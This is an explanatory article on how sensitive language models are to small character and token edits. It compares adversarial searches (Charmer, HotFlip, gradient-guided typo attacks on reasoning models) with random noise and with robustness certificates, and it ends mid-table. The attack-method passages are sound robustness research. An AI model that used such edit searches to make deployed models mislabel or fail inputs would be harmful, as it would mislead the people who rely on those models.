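# Small text changes as tests of worst-case and average-case sensitivity in language models

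## What continuity means for a system that reads text

A language model is a program that takes in a text and computes what text is likely to follow it. People use language models to answer questions, sort messages, write code and screen requests for harmful content. The text these models receive varies in ways that shouldn't matter, such as a mistyped word, a different synonym or a stray space at the end of a line. Sometimes the model's answer changes anyway. Researchers measure this sensitivity in two ways. Some look for the one small change that does the most damage, while others make small changes at random and count how often the answer changes. For the same model, the two results can differ by orders of magnitude and both be correct. Explaining why requires some terms, most of them from mathematics and an older dispute about ordinary software.

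### From text to answer

A language model processes text as tokens rather than characters. Before the model runs, a fixed program called a tokenizer cuts the text into these tokens, which are entries from a fixed vocabulary, typically whole common words and fragments that combine to form rarer ones. A change of one or two characters can therefore change more than one token. For example, a tokenizer might encode "because" as one token but the misspelling "becuase" as three fragments, which would move every later token two positions along.

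Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025) defines a transformer as a function from finite sequences of tokens to probability distributions over tokens. Given a sequence, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Internally, it turns each token in the sequence into a list of numbers and then does continuous arithmetic on those numbers.

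To get an answer longer than one token, the surrounding software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Other rules draw at random from the distribution. Greedy decoding is convenient for studying small edits because it involves no random draw, so a change in the answer should come from the change in the text.

When a model always gives its most probable answer, a small, smooth change in probabilities can change the answer abruptly. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.51 and "no" 0.49. An edit that moves 0.02 from "yes" to "no" reverses the answer. If the probabilities were 0.95 and 0.05, the same shift would leave the answer unchanged. The gap between the model's scores for its chosen answer and the runner-up is called the margin, which is 0.02 in the first case and 0.90 in the second. In a long answer,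 a narrow margin early on can matter a great deal, because a changed token becomes part of the input for every later step.

### Why engineers want continuity

An engineer who has seen a beam hold ten tonnes and then eleven does not need a separate test at ten and a half. The beam's behaviour varies gradually with the load, so each test gives information about nearby loads. Hamlet's slides, *Continuity in Software Systems*, summarise the method as sampling the behaviour often enough for continuity to cover the gaps between samples.

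*Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) is the classic statement that software lacks continuity. Its eight short essays explain why nobody could trust the software that the US missile-defence programme needed, and the first compares software with other engineered systems. Parnas wrote that a system described by continuous functions "can contain no hidden surprises", because small changes in its inputs produce correspondingly small changes in its outputs. Older switching systems jumped between discrete states, but they had so few that engineers could test them all. Computer hardware has vastly more states, but it consists largely of many copies of small circuits, which engineers can test exhaustively. Software is not described by continuous functions, and it has too many states, with too little repetition among them, for engineers to test it in either of these ways.

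Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explained how a lack of continuity makes it harder to show that a system is safe. A bridge builder can design for twice the expected load and infer that the normal load is comfortably safe. That inference needs continuity and an identifiable stress to build a margin against. Software failures come from particular, non-obvious combinations of events, so there is usually no single stress to increase. Testers must instead run the program and count failures, which is slow. For an observer who starts with no prior belief about the program, a run of *t* hours without failure gives only an even chance of another *t* hours without one. Expecting a billion hours without failure would therefore require a billion hours of testing. Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high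 dependability…* (2011) and judged the basic message still valid, although faster computers had made much longer tests practical.

*Continuity and Robustness of Programs* (Chaudhuri, Gulwani and Lublinerman, 2012) disputes Parnas's premise, arguing that a program can branch and still behave smoothly. It agrees that the usual culprit is the conditional branch, an if-then-else choice where a tiny change of input can send the program down a different path. But classic sorting methods are full of branches, and if each number in a list changes by at most 1, the number at each position in the sorted list also changes by at most 1. The paper's shortest-path example fits language models better. If the lengths of roads on a map change slightly, the length of the shortest route also changes slightly, but the route itself may switch to entirely different roads. A model's probabilities resemble the length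 of the route, and its greedily decoded answer resembles the route itself.

Chaudhuri and colleagues also argued that robustness makes random testing more effective. A robust program has no isolated "peaks", inputs at which the output is very different from the outputs close by, so random tests are more likely to reveal everything the program does. *Technical Perspective*, the commentary that *Communications of the ACM* published with the paper, suggests that coarse testing works as well as it does because programmers naturally strive toward continuity, preferring abstractions they can reason about. That explanation is plausible for a square-root routine but much weaker for a language model, whose behaviour comes from training and not from a programmer's preferences, so whether training produces isolated peaks has to be measured.

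### Putting numbers on steepness

Measuring continuity requires a definition of how near two texts are. The edit distance between two texts, also called Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one into the other. For example, "cat" and "cart" are one edit apart, and "because" and "becuase" are two apart, since swapping neighbouring letters takes two replacements. The neighbourhood of a text is the set of all texts reachable from it by a given kind and number of edits, such as every text within one character edit, or every text that results from replacing up to three words with synonyms.

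Neighbourhoods grow quickly with the number of edits. With an alphabet of the 95 printable characters on a standard keyboard, a fifty-character sentence has a little under 10,000 distinct neighbours at one edit: 4,700 by replacement, 4,795 by insertion and at most 50 by deletion. At two edits it has tens of millions.

Now write *x* for a text, *N(x)* for its neighbourhood, *p(·|x)* for the model's distribution over outputs, and *D* for some measure of how far apart two distributions are. With small changes of notation, the two central quantities are those of Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Sensitivity-Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models*. Worst-case sensitivity is a supremum:

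$$S_{\text{worst}}(x) = \sup_{x' \in N(x)} D\big(p(\cdot|x),\, p(\cdot|x')\big)$$

In a finite neighbourhood the supremum is just the largest value. Average-case sensitivity is an expectation:

$$S_{\text{avg}}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim \Pi(\cdot|x)}\Big[ D\big(p(\cdot|x),\, p(\cdot|x')\big) \Big]$$

Here *Π* is the perturbation distribution, which assigns each neighbour a probability. The average cannot exceed the worst case, and the two are equal only if *Π* assigns all its probability to neighbours that produce the worst case.

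For many purposes, we only need to know whether the answer changed. A flip is a change in the model's answer or label caused by an edit that should not have changed it. If the neighbours all have the same correct answer as the original, we can set *D* to 1 for a flip and 0 otherwise. The average-case sensitivity is then the flip rate, and the worst-case sensitivity is 1 if any neighbour flips the answer and 0 otherwise.

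If a question has 10,000 such neighbours, all equally likely under *Π*, and exactly one flips the answer, the average flip rate is 0.0001 but the worst case is a flip. A tester who draws 1,000 neighbours at random with replacement has about a 90% chance of missing the one that flips the answer, and would need roughly 30,000 draws for a 95% chance of finding it. Someone who knows which neighbour it is and can choose the text needs only one attempt.

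The same example shows that the average depends heavily on *Π*. Suppose the bad neighbour is a common typing slip that accounts for 5% of the typos people make in this sentence. The worst case is unchanged, but the average under real typing is now 0.05, five hundred times higher than before, for the same model and neighbourhood. An average-case figure is therefore close to meaningless without its distribution. Littlewood and Strigini similarly observed that when people speak loosely of a program's reliability, they mean its reliability in a particular environment.

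Average and worst-case sensitivity are easy to confuse. Hiremath and Hiremath chose the average as their working measure for two good reasons: sampling can estimate it, and it reflects typical behaviour. In their main theorem, though, they derive an upper limit on worst-case risk that contains the supremum, then replace the supremum with the average. The average is smaller than the supremum, so the resulting expression may no longer be an upper limit. A model trained to have low average sensitivity may also have low worst-case sensitivity, but this argument does not prove it.

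The third measure describes a whole function instead of one input. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) gives the standard definition for functions on vectors: *f* is Lipschitz continuous if there is a constant *K* such that the distance between *f(u)* and *f(v)* is never more than *K* times the distance between *u* and *v*. The Lipschitz constant *L* is the smallest *K* that works. For text, edit distance can replace the distance between vectors, and *L* is then the most that the output can change per edit.

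A Lipschitz constant and a margin together guarantee that a model's answer won't change within some number of edits. Suppose that each edit can move any answer's score by at most 0.1 (the Lipschitz constant, *L*), and that the model's chosen answer leads by 0.6 (the margin). After two edits, the chosen answer has lost at most 0.2 and any rival has gained at most 0.2, so the chosen answer still leads by at least 0.2. A third edit could close the gap completely. In general, the answer is safe against *r* edits whenever 2*Lr* is smaller than the margin. This kind of proof is called a certificate: it shows that no text in a stated neighbourhood changes the answer, or that any change stays below a stated bound.

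A usable *L* is hard to find. Luo and colleagues explain that when two functions are applied one after the other, the constant of the combination is at most the product of their constants. This gives a simple way to bound a deep network layer by layer, but the bound can be far too large to be useful. Thirty layers with a constant of 2 each give a bound of more than a billion, even if the network as a whole never amplifies a change by more than a small factor.

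### Every function on text is continuous

Formally, a function is continuous at *x* if, for any tolerance ε > 0, there is a distance δ > 0 such that every input closer to *x* than δ gives an output within ε of the output at *x*. Every function on text meets this definition when distance is measured in edits, because two distinct texts are always at least one edit apart. If δ is half an edit, the only text closer to *x* than δ is *x* itself, so the output cannot differ.

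Even a table that assigns a random answer to every possible text is continuous in the textbook sense, because the only arbitrarily small change to a text is no change. Chaudhuri and colleagues noted the same thing for programs that take whole numbers as input. Language models are therefore continuous functions of text, but calling them continuous is uninformative. The empirical question is how steep they are, meaning how much their output changes when the text changes slightly.

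If a model's output is a probability, its Lipschitz constant *L* is at most 1, because the output can never change by more than 1 and distinct texts are at least one edit apart. The Lipschitz condition is therefore informative only when *L* is well below 1. Since a chain of single edits can turn any text into any other, *L* is the largest change in output that any single edit causes. If a single edit anywhere among the possible inputs moves the output from 0 to 1, *L* is 1 for the entire model.

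Any useful model must give very different outputs for some pairs of nearly identical inputs. "Is 7 a prime number?" and "Is 8 a prime number?" differ by one character and have opposite answers. A model with a small global Lipschitz constant would have to get one of them wrong or be nearly undecided about both. Hamlet observed that software's strength lies in discontinuous specifications that no other technology can handle, and his examples included compilers and "other character-based processors", a group to which language models also belong. A sharp change in output is a fault only when the correct answer stays the same. This is why the definition of a flip includes the words "should not have changed it", and why experimenters often have to argue about whether their edits preserve meaning.

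Some stricter definitions of continuity do constrain functions on discrete inputs. Hamlet's slides give one due to Rosenfeld, for functions from whole numbers to whole numbers, in which the tolerance and the distance must both be at least 1. This rules out choosing a distance of half a step, so neighbouring inputs must give outputs at most one step apart. Dölz (2026), in *Beyond Lipschitz*, argues that a single global constant can be too coarse and replaces it with a discrete modulus of continuity, a nonlinear generalisation of the Lipschitz condition. The proposal is attractive here because it assesses the network against the regularity of the data, and the correct answers to real questions vary sharply in some places and hardly at all in others. However, Dölz's large-scale demonstration uses images, and applying the idea to text would still require a sensible distance between texts.

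Pasten and colleagues proved a continuity theorem for transformers that represent positions in the text by numbers within fixed bounds. They measure the distance between two token sequences of equal length as the share of positions at which they differ. They showed that for any ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that if two prompts end in the same token and differ in at most a share δ of their tokens, the next-token distributions differ by at most ε. The theorem is not trivial because the same δ works for prompts of every length. In a long enough prompt, a share δ amounts to many tokens, and even adversarially chosen changes to them cannot move the output by more than ε.

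How much this protects an ordinary prompt depends on the size of δ, and the theorem guarantees only that some positive δ exists. If δ were one in a thousand, a 500-token prompt would have no neighbours within that distance except itself, and continuity would hold trivially, as it does under the textbook definition. The theorem also doesn't cover changes to the final token. An insertion that shifts all later tokens can alter almost every position, so a single-character edit may be a very large change on this scale.

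The accompanying experiment gives encouraging but limited support for the theorem. Pasten and colleagues prompted models to continue a row of 190 zeros and changed randomly chosen symbols in the row, drawing 100 variants for each proportion of changes. With one symbol changed, no variant altered any model's next token. With nine changed, only two models' next tokens ever changed. Changes near the end of the row had the most effect and changes near the beginning almost none. But random samples give only average-case evidence for a worst-case theorem. If each change turns a 0 into a 1, there are 189 ways to change one symbol, and 100 random draws cannot have covered them all.

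Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025) use "continuous" in a different sense in *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*. They argue that transformers learn to represent sentences as continuous functions over a continuous input space. This finding is about how a model would treat inputs that users cannot type because they lie between actual texts. Even if a function is smooth between two texts, its value can differ greatly from one to the other.

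### Searches, proofs and the gap between them

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs for which a model answers correctly on every text in the neighbourhood, including the original. It is a worst-case measure because one wrong answer in the neighbourhood is enough for the input to count as a failure. Researchers can compute it directly only for small neighbourhoods, so for larger ones they bound it from above and below.

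One approach is to search for a flip. A program tries edits, keeps those that do the most damage, and continues until it finds a flip or runs out of budget. Anyone can confirm a flip by running the model on the edited text. A failed search by a strong method may raise confidence that no flip exists, but the program could have missed one. The inputs that survive a search include all the robust ones and possibly some others, so robust accuracy measured by search is an upper bound on the true figure.

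Certificates, by contrast, give a lower bound on the share of inputs that are robust. An input with a valid certificate and a correct answer is certainly robust. An input without a certificate may also be robust if the proof technique is too crude to show it, as with the thirty multiplied layers.

Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, a search finds flips for 300 of those, and a proof method certifies another 250. True robust accuracy is then between 25% and 60%, because the remaining 350 correct answers are unresolved. A better search would lower the 60%, and a better proof method would raise the 25%, without any change to the model. So comparing two models on searched robust accuracy partly measures how well the search suits each of them.

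The same caution applies to any maximum reported over a sample. *DocXEval* (2026), an evaluation of methods for explaining how models read documents, defines maximum sensitivity as the largest change in an explanation within a given radius of the input. In practice, it takes the largest change among a number of random perturbations and computes the average from the same sample. The sample average can err in either direction and tends to settle as the sample grows, but the sample maximum can never exceed the true maximum. In the example with one bad neighbour in 10,000, it would usually fall short by the whole distance between "never" and "yes".

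The gap between the upper and lower bounds closes when a neighbourhood is small enough to test every member, because a search that finds no counterexample then proves that none exists there. A computer can easily test the ten thousand one-edit neighbours of a fifty-character sentence.

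## Checking every one-character edit of a sentence

Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) ran this kind of exhaustive test in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*. They trained small text classifiers and ran them on every text within one character edit of each test text. Their main purpose was to evaluate a new kind of certificate, but the exhaustive test also gives the exact worst case, so it shows how close a search and two proof methods come to that worst case.

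### The exact worst case

The classifiers are tiny by current standards. Each reads text one character at a time, without a tokenizer, and has a single convolutional layer, which slides a window of five or ten characters along the text and does the same arithmetic at every position. The four datasets were AG-News (news items to sort by topic), SST-2 (sentences from film reviews to label positive or negative), IMDB (whole film reviews with the same two labels) and Fake-News (articles to label reliable or unreliable). The researchers tested up to 1,000 texts from each dataset except Fake-News, where they tested only 50 because the articles are so long that checking every one-character edit took at least 16 minutes per article.

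The neighbourhoods allow any insertion, deletion or replacement, using every character that occurs in the dataset, with capitals converted to lower case. The largest neighbourhood contained 33,742 texts in SST-2 and 85,686 in AG-News.

The table gives the percentage of test texts that the models labelled correctly, averaged over three training runs. The last four columns give this percentage when one edit is allowed. All figures come from models trained with *p* = 2, which gave the best accuracy on AG-News and SST-2. The setting *p* determines how the method measures the length of a vector.

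| Dataset | Unedited text | After a search | Every neighbour tested | Certified by Lipschitz constant | Certified by interval bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 74.80 | 62.20 | 62.07 | 38.80 | 29.10 |
| SST-2 | 69.95 | 48.81 | 48.78 | 14.57 | 16.06 |
| Fake-News | 98.00 | 88.67 | 88.67 | 87.33 | 87.33 |
| IMDB | 60.60 | 46.87 | 46.73 | 8.67 | 37.57 |

Testing every neighbour lowers accuracy on AG-News from 74.80% to 62.07%, so about 17% of the texts a model labels correctly have at least one neighbour that it labels wrongly. On SST-2, the share is about 30%.

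Some of the SST-2 flips may not be mistakes. The test assumes that every neighbour has the same correct label as the original, but one replacement turns "not funny" into "now funny". This should matter much less for AG-News, since a one-character edit rarely changes a news item's topic.

If the longest AG-News text has only one bad neighbour, a uniformly random edit causes a flip about once in 86,000 tries. The chance is higher for shorter texts, which have fewer neighbours, and for texts with several bad neighbours.

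The paper reports whether each text has a one-character edit that changes the model's label, but not how many such edits it has, so the average-case sensitivity remains almost completely unknown. For a uniformly random edit to a correctly labelled AG-News text, the flip rate could be as low as two in a million, if each vulnerable text has only one edit that flips its label, or in principle as high as 17%, if every edit to a vulnerable text does. Counting the flips would have given both the worst case and the average from the same runs.

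### How well a search does

The search in the table is Charmer, which Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues introduced in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024). It treats a text as a row of positions, one for each character and one for each gap, including the two ends, so "Hello" has eleven positions. Every one-character edit either puts a character at one of these positions or empties it. Different edits can produce the same text, as when deleting either "l" from "Hello" gives "Helo". Multiplying the number of positions by the number of options at each therefore gives only an upper limit on the number of neighbours.

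Charmer first places a test character, normally a space, at each position in turn and measures how much this worsens the model's prediction. It then tries every character at the 20 most sensitive positions and keeps the edit that worsens the prediction most. If the predicted label has not flipped, it repeats the process from the edited text. SST-2 sentences have 214 positions on average, so each round tries every character at only about a tenth of them. Choosing 20 positions at random flipped far fewer labels, while testing more than the 20 most sensitive positions added little.

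Charmer's results are very close to those of exhaustive search. Across all four datasets and three values of *p*, its estimate of robust accuracy at one edit is never more than 0.17 percentage points too high. For the AG-News models in the table, it found about 378 of the 382 cases in which a flip existed, in a quarter of the time exhaustive search took.

This is good evidence that a strong search can nearly reach the true worst case, but only for one edit and one-layer models. The search can't be checked at two edits because the exhaustive test ran out of time. The longest AG-News text has several billion two-edit neighbours. Charmer's estimate of robust accuracy at two edits is 46.47%, which may be too high because Charmer chooses the best first edit before trying a second, so it can miss a pair of edits that flip the prediction only in combination.

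The search also works on transformers, unlike the certificates below. BERT, a transformer from 2018, labelled 92.43% of SST-2 sentences correctly, and Charmer flipped 64% of those with a single edit. A faster version, allowed up to ten edits, flipped 95% of the SST-2 answers that Llama 2-Chat 7B, a chat model from 2023, had got right. It used 2.55 edits on average. The true shares are at least this high, because a search can miss edits that would flip an answer but can't count flips that don't exist.

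### From layer constants to a certificate

A certificate calculates the most that one edit could move the margin, which replaces thousands of runs. LipsLev, the certification method in the 2025 paper, does this by multiplying the maximum factors by which each layer of the network can amplify an edit.

The inner layers produce sequences of vectors, which ordinary edit distance cannot compare. LipsLev therefore uses an extension called the ERP distance. Inserting or deleting a vector costs its length, replacing one vector with another costs the distance between them, and the distance between two sequences is the cost of the cheapest way to turn one into the other. The argument then has four steps:

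1. The network converts each character into a vector, called its embedding. One edit inserts, deletes or replaces one vector, so it costs at most *M(E)*, which is either the length of the longest embedding or the greatest distance between two embeddings, whichever is larger.
2. In the convolutional layer, each vector contributes to *q* outputs, where *q* is the width of the window. The layer multiplies the distance by at most *M(K)*, the sum of the norms of its *q* weight matrices. (The norm of a matrix is the most it can stretch a vector.)
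3. The network sets negative numbers to zero and adds up the vectors from all positions. Neither operation can increase the distance.
4. The last layer turns the total into a score for each label, using a weight vector *w* per label. The margin between the chosen label *y* and a rival *z* changes by at most the length of *w<sub>y</sub>* − *w<sub>z</sub>* times the change in the total.

Multiplying these limits gives a Lipschitz constant for the margin:

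$$G_{y,z} = \|w_y - w_z\| \cdot M(K) \cdot M(E)$$

A deeper network has one factor *M(K)* for each convolutional layer. If *g* is the margin on the original text *x*, then *k* edits can reduce it by at most *k* times *G*. The certified radius is the number of edits that the margin can absorb, taking the worst rival:

$$k^*(x) = \min_{z \neq y} \left\lfloor \frac{g_{y,z}(x)}{G_{y,z}} \right\rfloor$$

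The brackets mean rounding down. With a margin of 2.7 and a constant of 1, the radius is 2. (If the ratio is exactly a whole number, the last edit could produce a tie, so a strict proof gives one edit fewer.)

The earlier rule, that 2*Lr* must stay below the margin, contained a factor of 2 because it bounded each score separately. LipsLev avoids this factor by bounding the margin directly. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) gives a general version for networks with vector inputs, in which the factor is between 1 and 2, depending on how one measures the distance between two sets of scores.

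Computing the radius takes one run of the network. For the AG-News models in the table, this took about a hundredth of a second, compared with 29 seconds for exhaustive testing. The certificates covered 38.80% of texts at one edit, or about five-eighths of those that are robust. At two edits they covered 13.93%. Charmer's upper bound was 46.47%, so the true share of robust texts could be almost anywhere between those two figures, which are more than 30 points apart.

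Long texts do much better. On 1,000 Fake-News articles, with models trained at *p* = 1, LipsLev certified 76% at two edits and 4% at ten. One likely reason is that the scores add up contributions from every position, so a long article can have a large margin, while a single edit still changes that margin by at most *G*. In the exhaustive test, the robust AG-News texts were also longer, averaging 248 characters compared with 221 for the others. Abad Rocamora and colleagues suggest that changing one character affects the meaning of a longer text less.

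A certificate guarantees that the model's label stays the same, whether or not it is right. Brau and colleagues point out that if a model is confidently wrong about a text, the certificate only proves that it stays confidently wrong on nearby texts. The certified figures above count only texts that the model labels correctly.

### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation, an older proof method, tracks a lower and an upper limit for every number inside the network, starting from the range of permitted inputs. It then checks whether the lower limit on the chosen label's score is higher than the upper limit on every other label's score.

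The method works well for images, where each pixel can vary a little, but poorly for text. It needs inputs of fixed length, which rules out insertions and deletions. Even with replacements alone, the edit could be at any position, so the limits at every position have to allow for every character. Together, those limits permit every text of that length, which makes a useful proof impossible.

Po-Sen Huang and colleagues avoided this problem in 2019. They ran each neighbour through the first part of the network and set the limits only after the network had combined the positions. Their edits replaced characters with nearby keys on the keyboard, which gave at most 722 neighbours for an AG-News text. The approach makes little sense with 85,686 neighbours. On AG-News it took slightly longer than exhaustive testing and certified 29.10% of texts, when the exact share was 62.07%. It beat LipsLev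 on SST-2 and IMDB, by a wide margin on IMDB, but for one edit it always takes about as long as exhaustive testing.

### What a small constant costs

The convolutional models in the table were all specially trained to keep their constants small. LipsLev divides each layer's output by that layer's constant during training, so the constant for the whole network is at most 1. This limit is informative because the scores, unlike probabilities, can exceed 1, and any text with a margin above 1 gets a certificate.

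To measure how much the constraint lowers accuracy, Abad Rocamora and colleagues also trained the same small network on SST-2 without it. With *p* = ∞, the ordinary model reached 89.0% accuracy and had a constant of about 2,850. It would have needed a margin of that size to certify a single edit, and it certified no texts. The constrained model certified 7.3% of texts, but its accuracy was only 62.8%, compared with 55.7% for always giving the more common label.

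A small penalty on the constant during training reduced it to 65 and kept accuracy at 80.8%, but certified accuracy was still zero. A heavy penalty raised certified accuracy to 55.7%, the highest in the experiment, by making the model give nearly the same answer to every input. Certified accuracy can therefore be misleading without the accuracy on unedited text.

The zero for the ordinary model does not show that it is fragile. However, the BERT results suggest that ordinary training leaves many answers that one edit can flip, and that another kind of training can prevent many of these flips with a smaller loss of accuracy. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained BERT on the edits that Charmer found, the share of correct answers that one edit could flip fell from 64% to 20%, while accuracy fell from 92.4% to 87.2%.

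Those figures imply a robust accuracy of at most 69% at one edit, compared with an exact 49% for the certifiable SST-2 models in the table. The comparison is rough because the models and alphabets differ, and because the true figure could be well below 69% if the search missed many successful edits. Charmer came close to the exact answer on the small models, so it seems likely that the BERT model is more robust, though nobody has proved it.

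### Obstacles for transformers

Exhaustive testing works on any model but requires one run per neighbour. Extending the certificates to transformers would make larger neighbourhoods practical to check, but this is much harder. Abad Rocamora and colleagues name three obstacles. Transformers normally use a tokenizer, and the calculation would need a Lipschitz constant for it. Without a tokenizer, transformers tend to perform poorly on character-level tasks. They also have no finite Lipschitz constant when their inputs can be arbitrary vectors. Depth is a further problem, because both accuracy and certified accuracy fell when the researchers added convolutional layers, up to four.

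Nidhögg (2026) analysed the tokenization method used by GPT-2 and many later models in *The Left Ripple of Byte-Pair Encoding*. The method starts from single symbols and merges neighbouring pairs according to a ranked list of rules. Suppose the only rule merges two a's. A row of 100 a's then becomes 50 tokens. Adding another "a" at the front moves every token boundary, but the new token list differs from the old one only by a single "a" at the end. Edit distance between token lists is therefore a better measure here than the number of positions that differ.

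Nidhögg proved that one edit can change only a bounded number of tokens if each rule that creates a token comes before the rules that use it, as in GPT-2's list. For lists of *m* rules, the largest possible change is between roughly *m*²/10 and *m*²/2 tokens. So the missing constant exists, but with GPT-2's 50,000 rules, the general upper limit is over a billion tokens. GPT-2's own constant could be far smaller, especially as its software first splits text into word-like pieces, a step the analysis leaves out.

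Typical changes are much smaller than that, though still large. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026) measured five tokenizers at a noise level of 0.1. Character noise changed the token list by 66–86% of its original length, and word noise by 9–11%. If the noise level is the share of units edited, altering a tenth of the characters affects far more words than altering a tenth of the words. The gap therefore doesn't mean that a single typo changes the token list seven times as much as a single changed word.

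The effect carries over into the model's internal representation. *Small Data, Big Noise* (2026) found that edits that break up a token often push a sentence's embedding far from those seen in training, while most word edits leave it nearby. It addressed this by training on damaging one-character edits. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) also used one-character edits to make the text half of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, more robust. Neither method provides a certificate of robustness.

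Inside the transformer, the obstacle to bounding how much the output can change is attention, which updates each token's vector using the others. Attention multiplies quantities that both depend on the input, so its output can change arbitrarily fast as the input vectors grow. With real text, the input vectors can't grow without limit, because a finite vocabulary has a longest embedding. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) uses this limit to derive a bound: when *k* tokens differ, the output changes by at most a constant times √*k*. But the constant grows with the length of the text and with the product of several weight norms, so it may be too large for the bound to certify anything.

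Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) show in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* how large such products can become. They modified attention, removed a standard normalisation step and limited the weights throughout training. A model with 145 million parameters and a constant below 10 predicted the next token correctly 21.2% of the time, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. Matching the ordinary model's accuracy raised the bound to 10²⁶⁴. The true constant may be far lower, since the numbers inside the network stayed small in practice, but a certificate has to use the bound.

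Even a small bound of this kind would not certify a model against typos. Newhouse and colleagues measure the distance between two inputs by the token whose vector changes most. Replacing one token can therefore count as much as replacing all of them, and a certificate against any single replacement would also cover every other text of the same length. A useful certificate for text needs a distance that adds up over edits, as the ERP distance does.

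Another approach is to analyse attention more exactly. In *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, Ataei (2026) studied single attention heads, the units that carry out attention in parallel within each layer. If the attending token's vector can vary freely within a box, finding the exact worst case is NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. But Ataei gives an efficient exact method for a fixed list of possible token substitutions, which is closer to what a typo does, at least in the first layer. On GPT-2 small, Ataei's approximate certificates for continuous changes were tighter than standard bound propagation for every head, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. Certifying the whole model would still require combining 144 heads across twelve layers, and the other bounds become too large to use when layers are combined.

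Randomized smoothing avoids these calculations by certifying a vote over randomly altered copies of the text, and *AdaptDel* (2025) applies it to edit distance.

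## Chosen edits compared with random edits of the same number

When a neighbourhood allows several edits, researchers cannot test every text in it, but they can compare the worst edits they find with typical ones. They make two versions of each text with the same number of edits, one using edits chosen by a search and the other, a matched random control, using edits chosen at random. Without the control, a fall in accuracy after a search is hard to interpret, because the search may have found unusual weak points or the model may perform badly on any text with that many edits.

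Two experiments that compared chosen edits with the same number of random edits gave very different gaps. In one, chosen typos lowered a model's accuracy more than four times as much as random typos did. In the other, chosen tokens raised a model's loss only about one and a half times as much as random tokens did. Much of the difference comes from what each search could change and how much damage the random edits did.

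### Random noise and HotFlip

Research on chosen edits and research on random edits began separately. In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov and Bisk (2017) tested translation systems on noisy text without searching for the most harmful edits. They replaced one letter in every word with a letter from a neighbouring key and scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. A French-to-English system's score fell from 42.5 to 8.3. When they instead inserted misspellings that people had made, which were available for about 40% of the words, it fell to 17.4. These are average-case results, though for a very large amount of noise.

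Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, supplied the other half, a fast way to find damaging edits. Their classifier receives each character as a list of numbers with one entry for every character in the alphabet. The entry for the character that is present is 1, and all the others are 0. The gradient gives the rate at which the model's loss (a measure of how badly it predicts the correct label) would rise if one of these entries increased slightly. Replacing character *a* with character *b* at position *i* lowers one entry from 1 to 0 and raises another from 0 to 1. HotFlip therefore estimates the change in the loss *J* as

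$$\Delta J \approx \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_{i,b}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_{i,a}}$$

In one of the paper's examples, a news item describes a township's birthday celebrations "in a mood of optimism". Changing "mood" to "mooP" changed the classifier's prediction from "World" (57% confidence) to "Sci/Tech" (95%). Suppose the gradient at the last letter of "mood" was −0.4 for "d", 1.1 for "P" and 0.3 for "t". The estimated rise in loss is then 1.1 − (−0.4) = 1.5 for "P" and 0.3 − (−0.4) = 0.7 for "t", so HotFlip would choose "P" over "t".

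Choosing edits by gradient is fast because one run of the network and one backward pass estimate the effect of every possible replacement at every position. A text of 250 characters with an alphabet of 70 has 17,250 possible single-character replacements, and testing them directly would take a separate run for each.

The estimate can be wrong because it assumes the loss keeps changing at its initial rate all the way from one letter to the other. In the example, the loss might level off on the way to "P" and rise by only 0.6, but steepen on the way to "t" and rise by 0.9. HotFlip would then have picked the wrong letter. Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou (2018), in *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation*, checked the estimates against the true changes in a translation model. The rank correlation was 0.61, where 1 would mean that the two rankings agreed exactly, so the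 estimates are good enough for drawing up a shortlist but not for identifying the worst edit.

HotFlip combines edits by keeping the ten most promising edited texts at each step and editing each of them further. When allowed to change up to 10% of the characters, it made the news classifier give a wrong label with at least 90% confidence on more than 90% of texts. It did much more damage than an attack that tried random character changes. Human readers' median accuracy fell only from 87.5% to 85.7%. One reason may be that the search rejected any edit that produced another word in the vocabulary, which rules out most changes like "not" to "now".

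### Four typos in a reasoning question

Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors*, applied a similar search to chat models that reason step by step. They allowed only four kinds of slip: a neighbouring key, a doubled letter, a missing letter and an extra space. Their search repeats a short loop:

1. Use the gradient to rank the words of the question by influence, and keep the top few.
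2. Pick one of these words, a letter in it and a slip at random. Repeat this to build a batch of candidate questions.
3. Run the model on every candidate and keep the one that best serves the search's goal.
4. Start again from that text, until it has the required number of typos.

The search in step 3 favours typos that make the model more likely to reply that it is unable to answer the question. This goal works for any question, whereas aiming for a wrong answer would require someone to specify one for each question. But it is only a proxy for what the experiment measures, since the typo that most encourages this reply may not be the one most likely to cause a calculation error.

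For the control, Gan and colleagues drew the words, letters and slips at random from the same list. The tests were GSM8K (school maths problems), BBH (a mixture of reasoning puzzles) and MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions). The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Test | No typos | Four random typos | Four chosen typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | GSM8K | 43.7 | 39.2 | 27.1 |
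| Mistral-7B | BBH | 50.0 | 48.4 | 39.1 |
| Mistral-7B | MMLU | 56.6 | 54.8 | 48.3 |
| Mistral-7B | Average | 50.1 | 47.5 | 38.2 |
| Vicuna-33B | GSM8K | 38.2 | 37.4 | 26.4 |
| Vicuna-33B | BBH | 52.1 | 52.2 | 42.5 |
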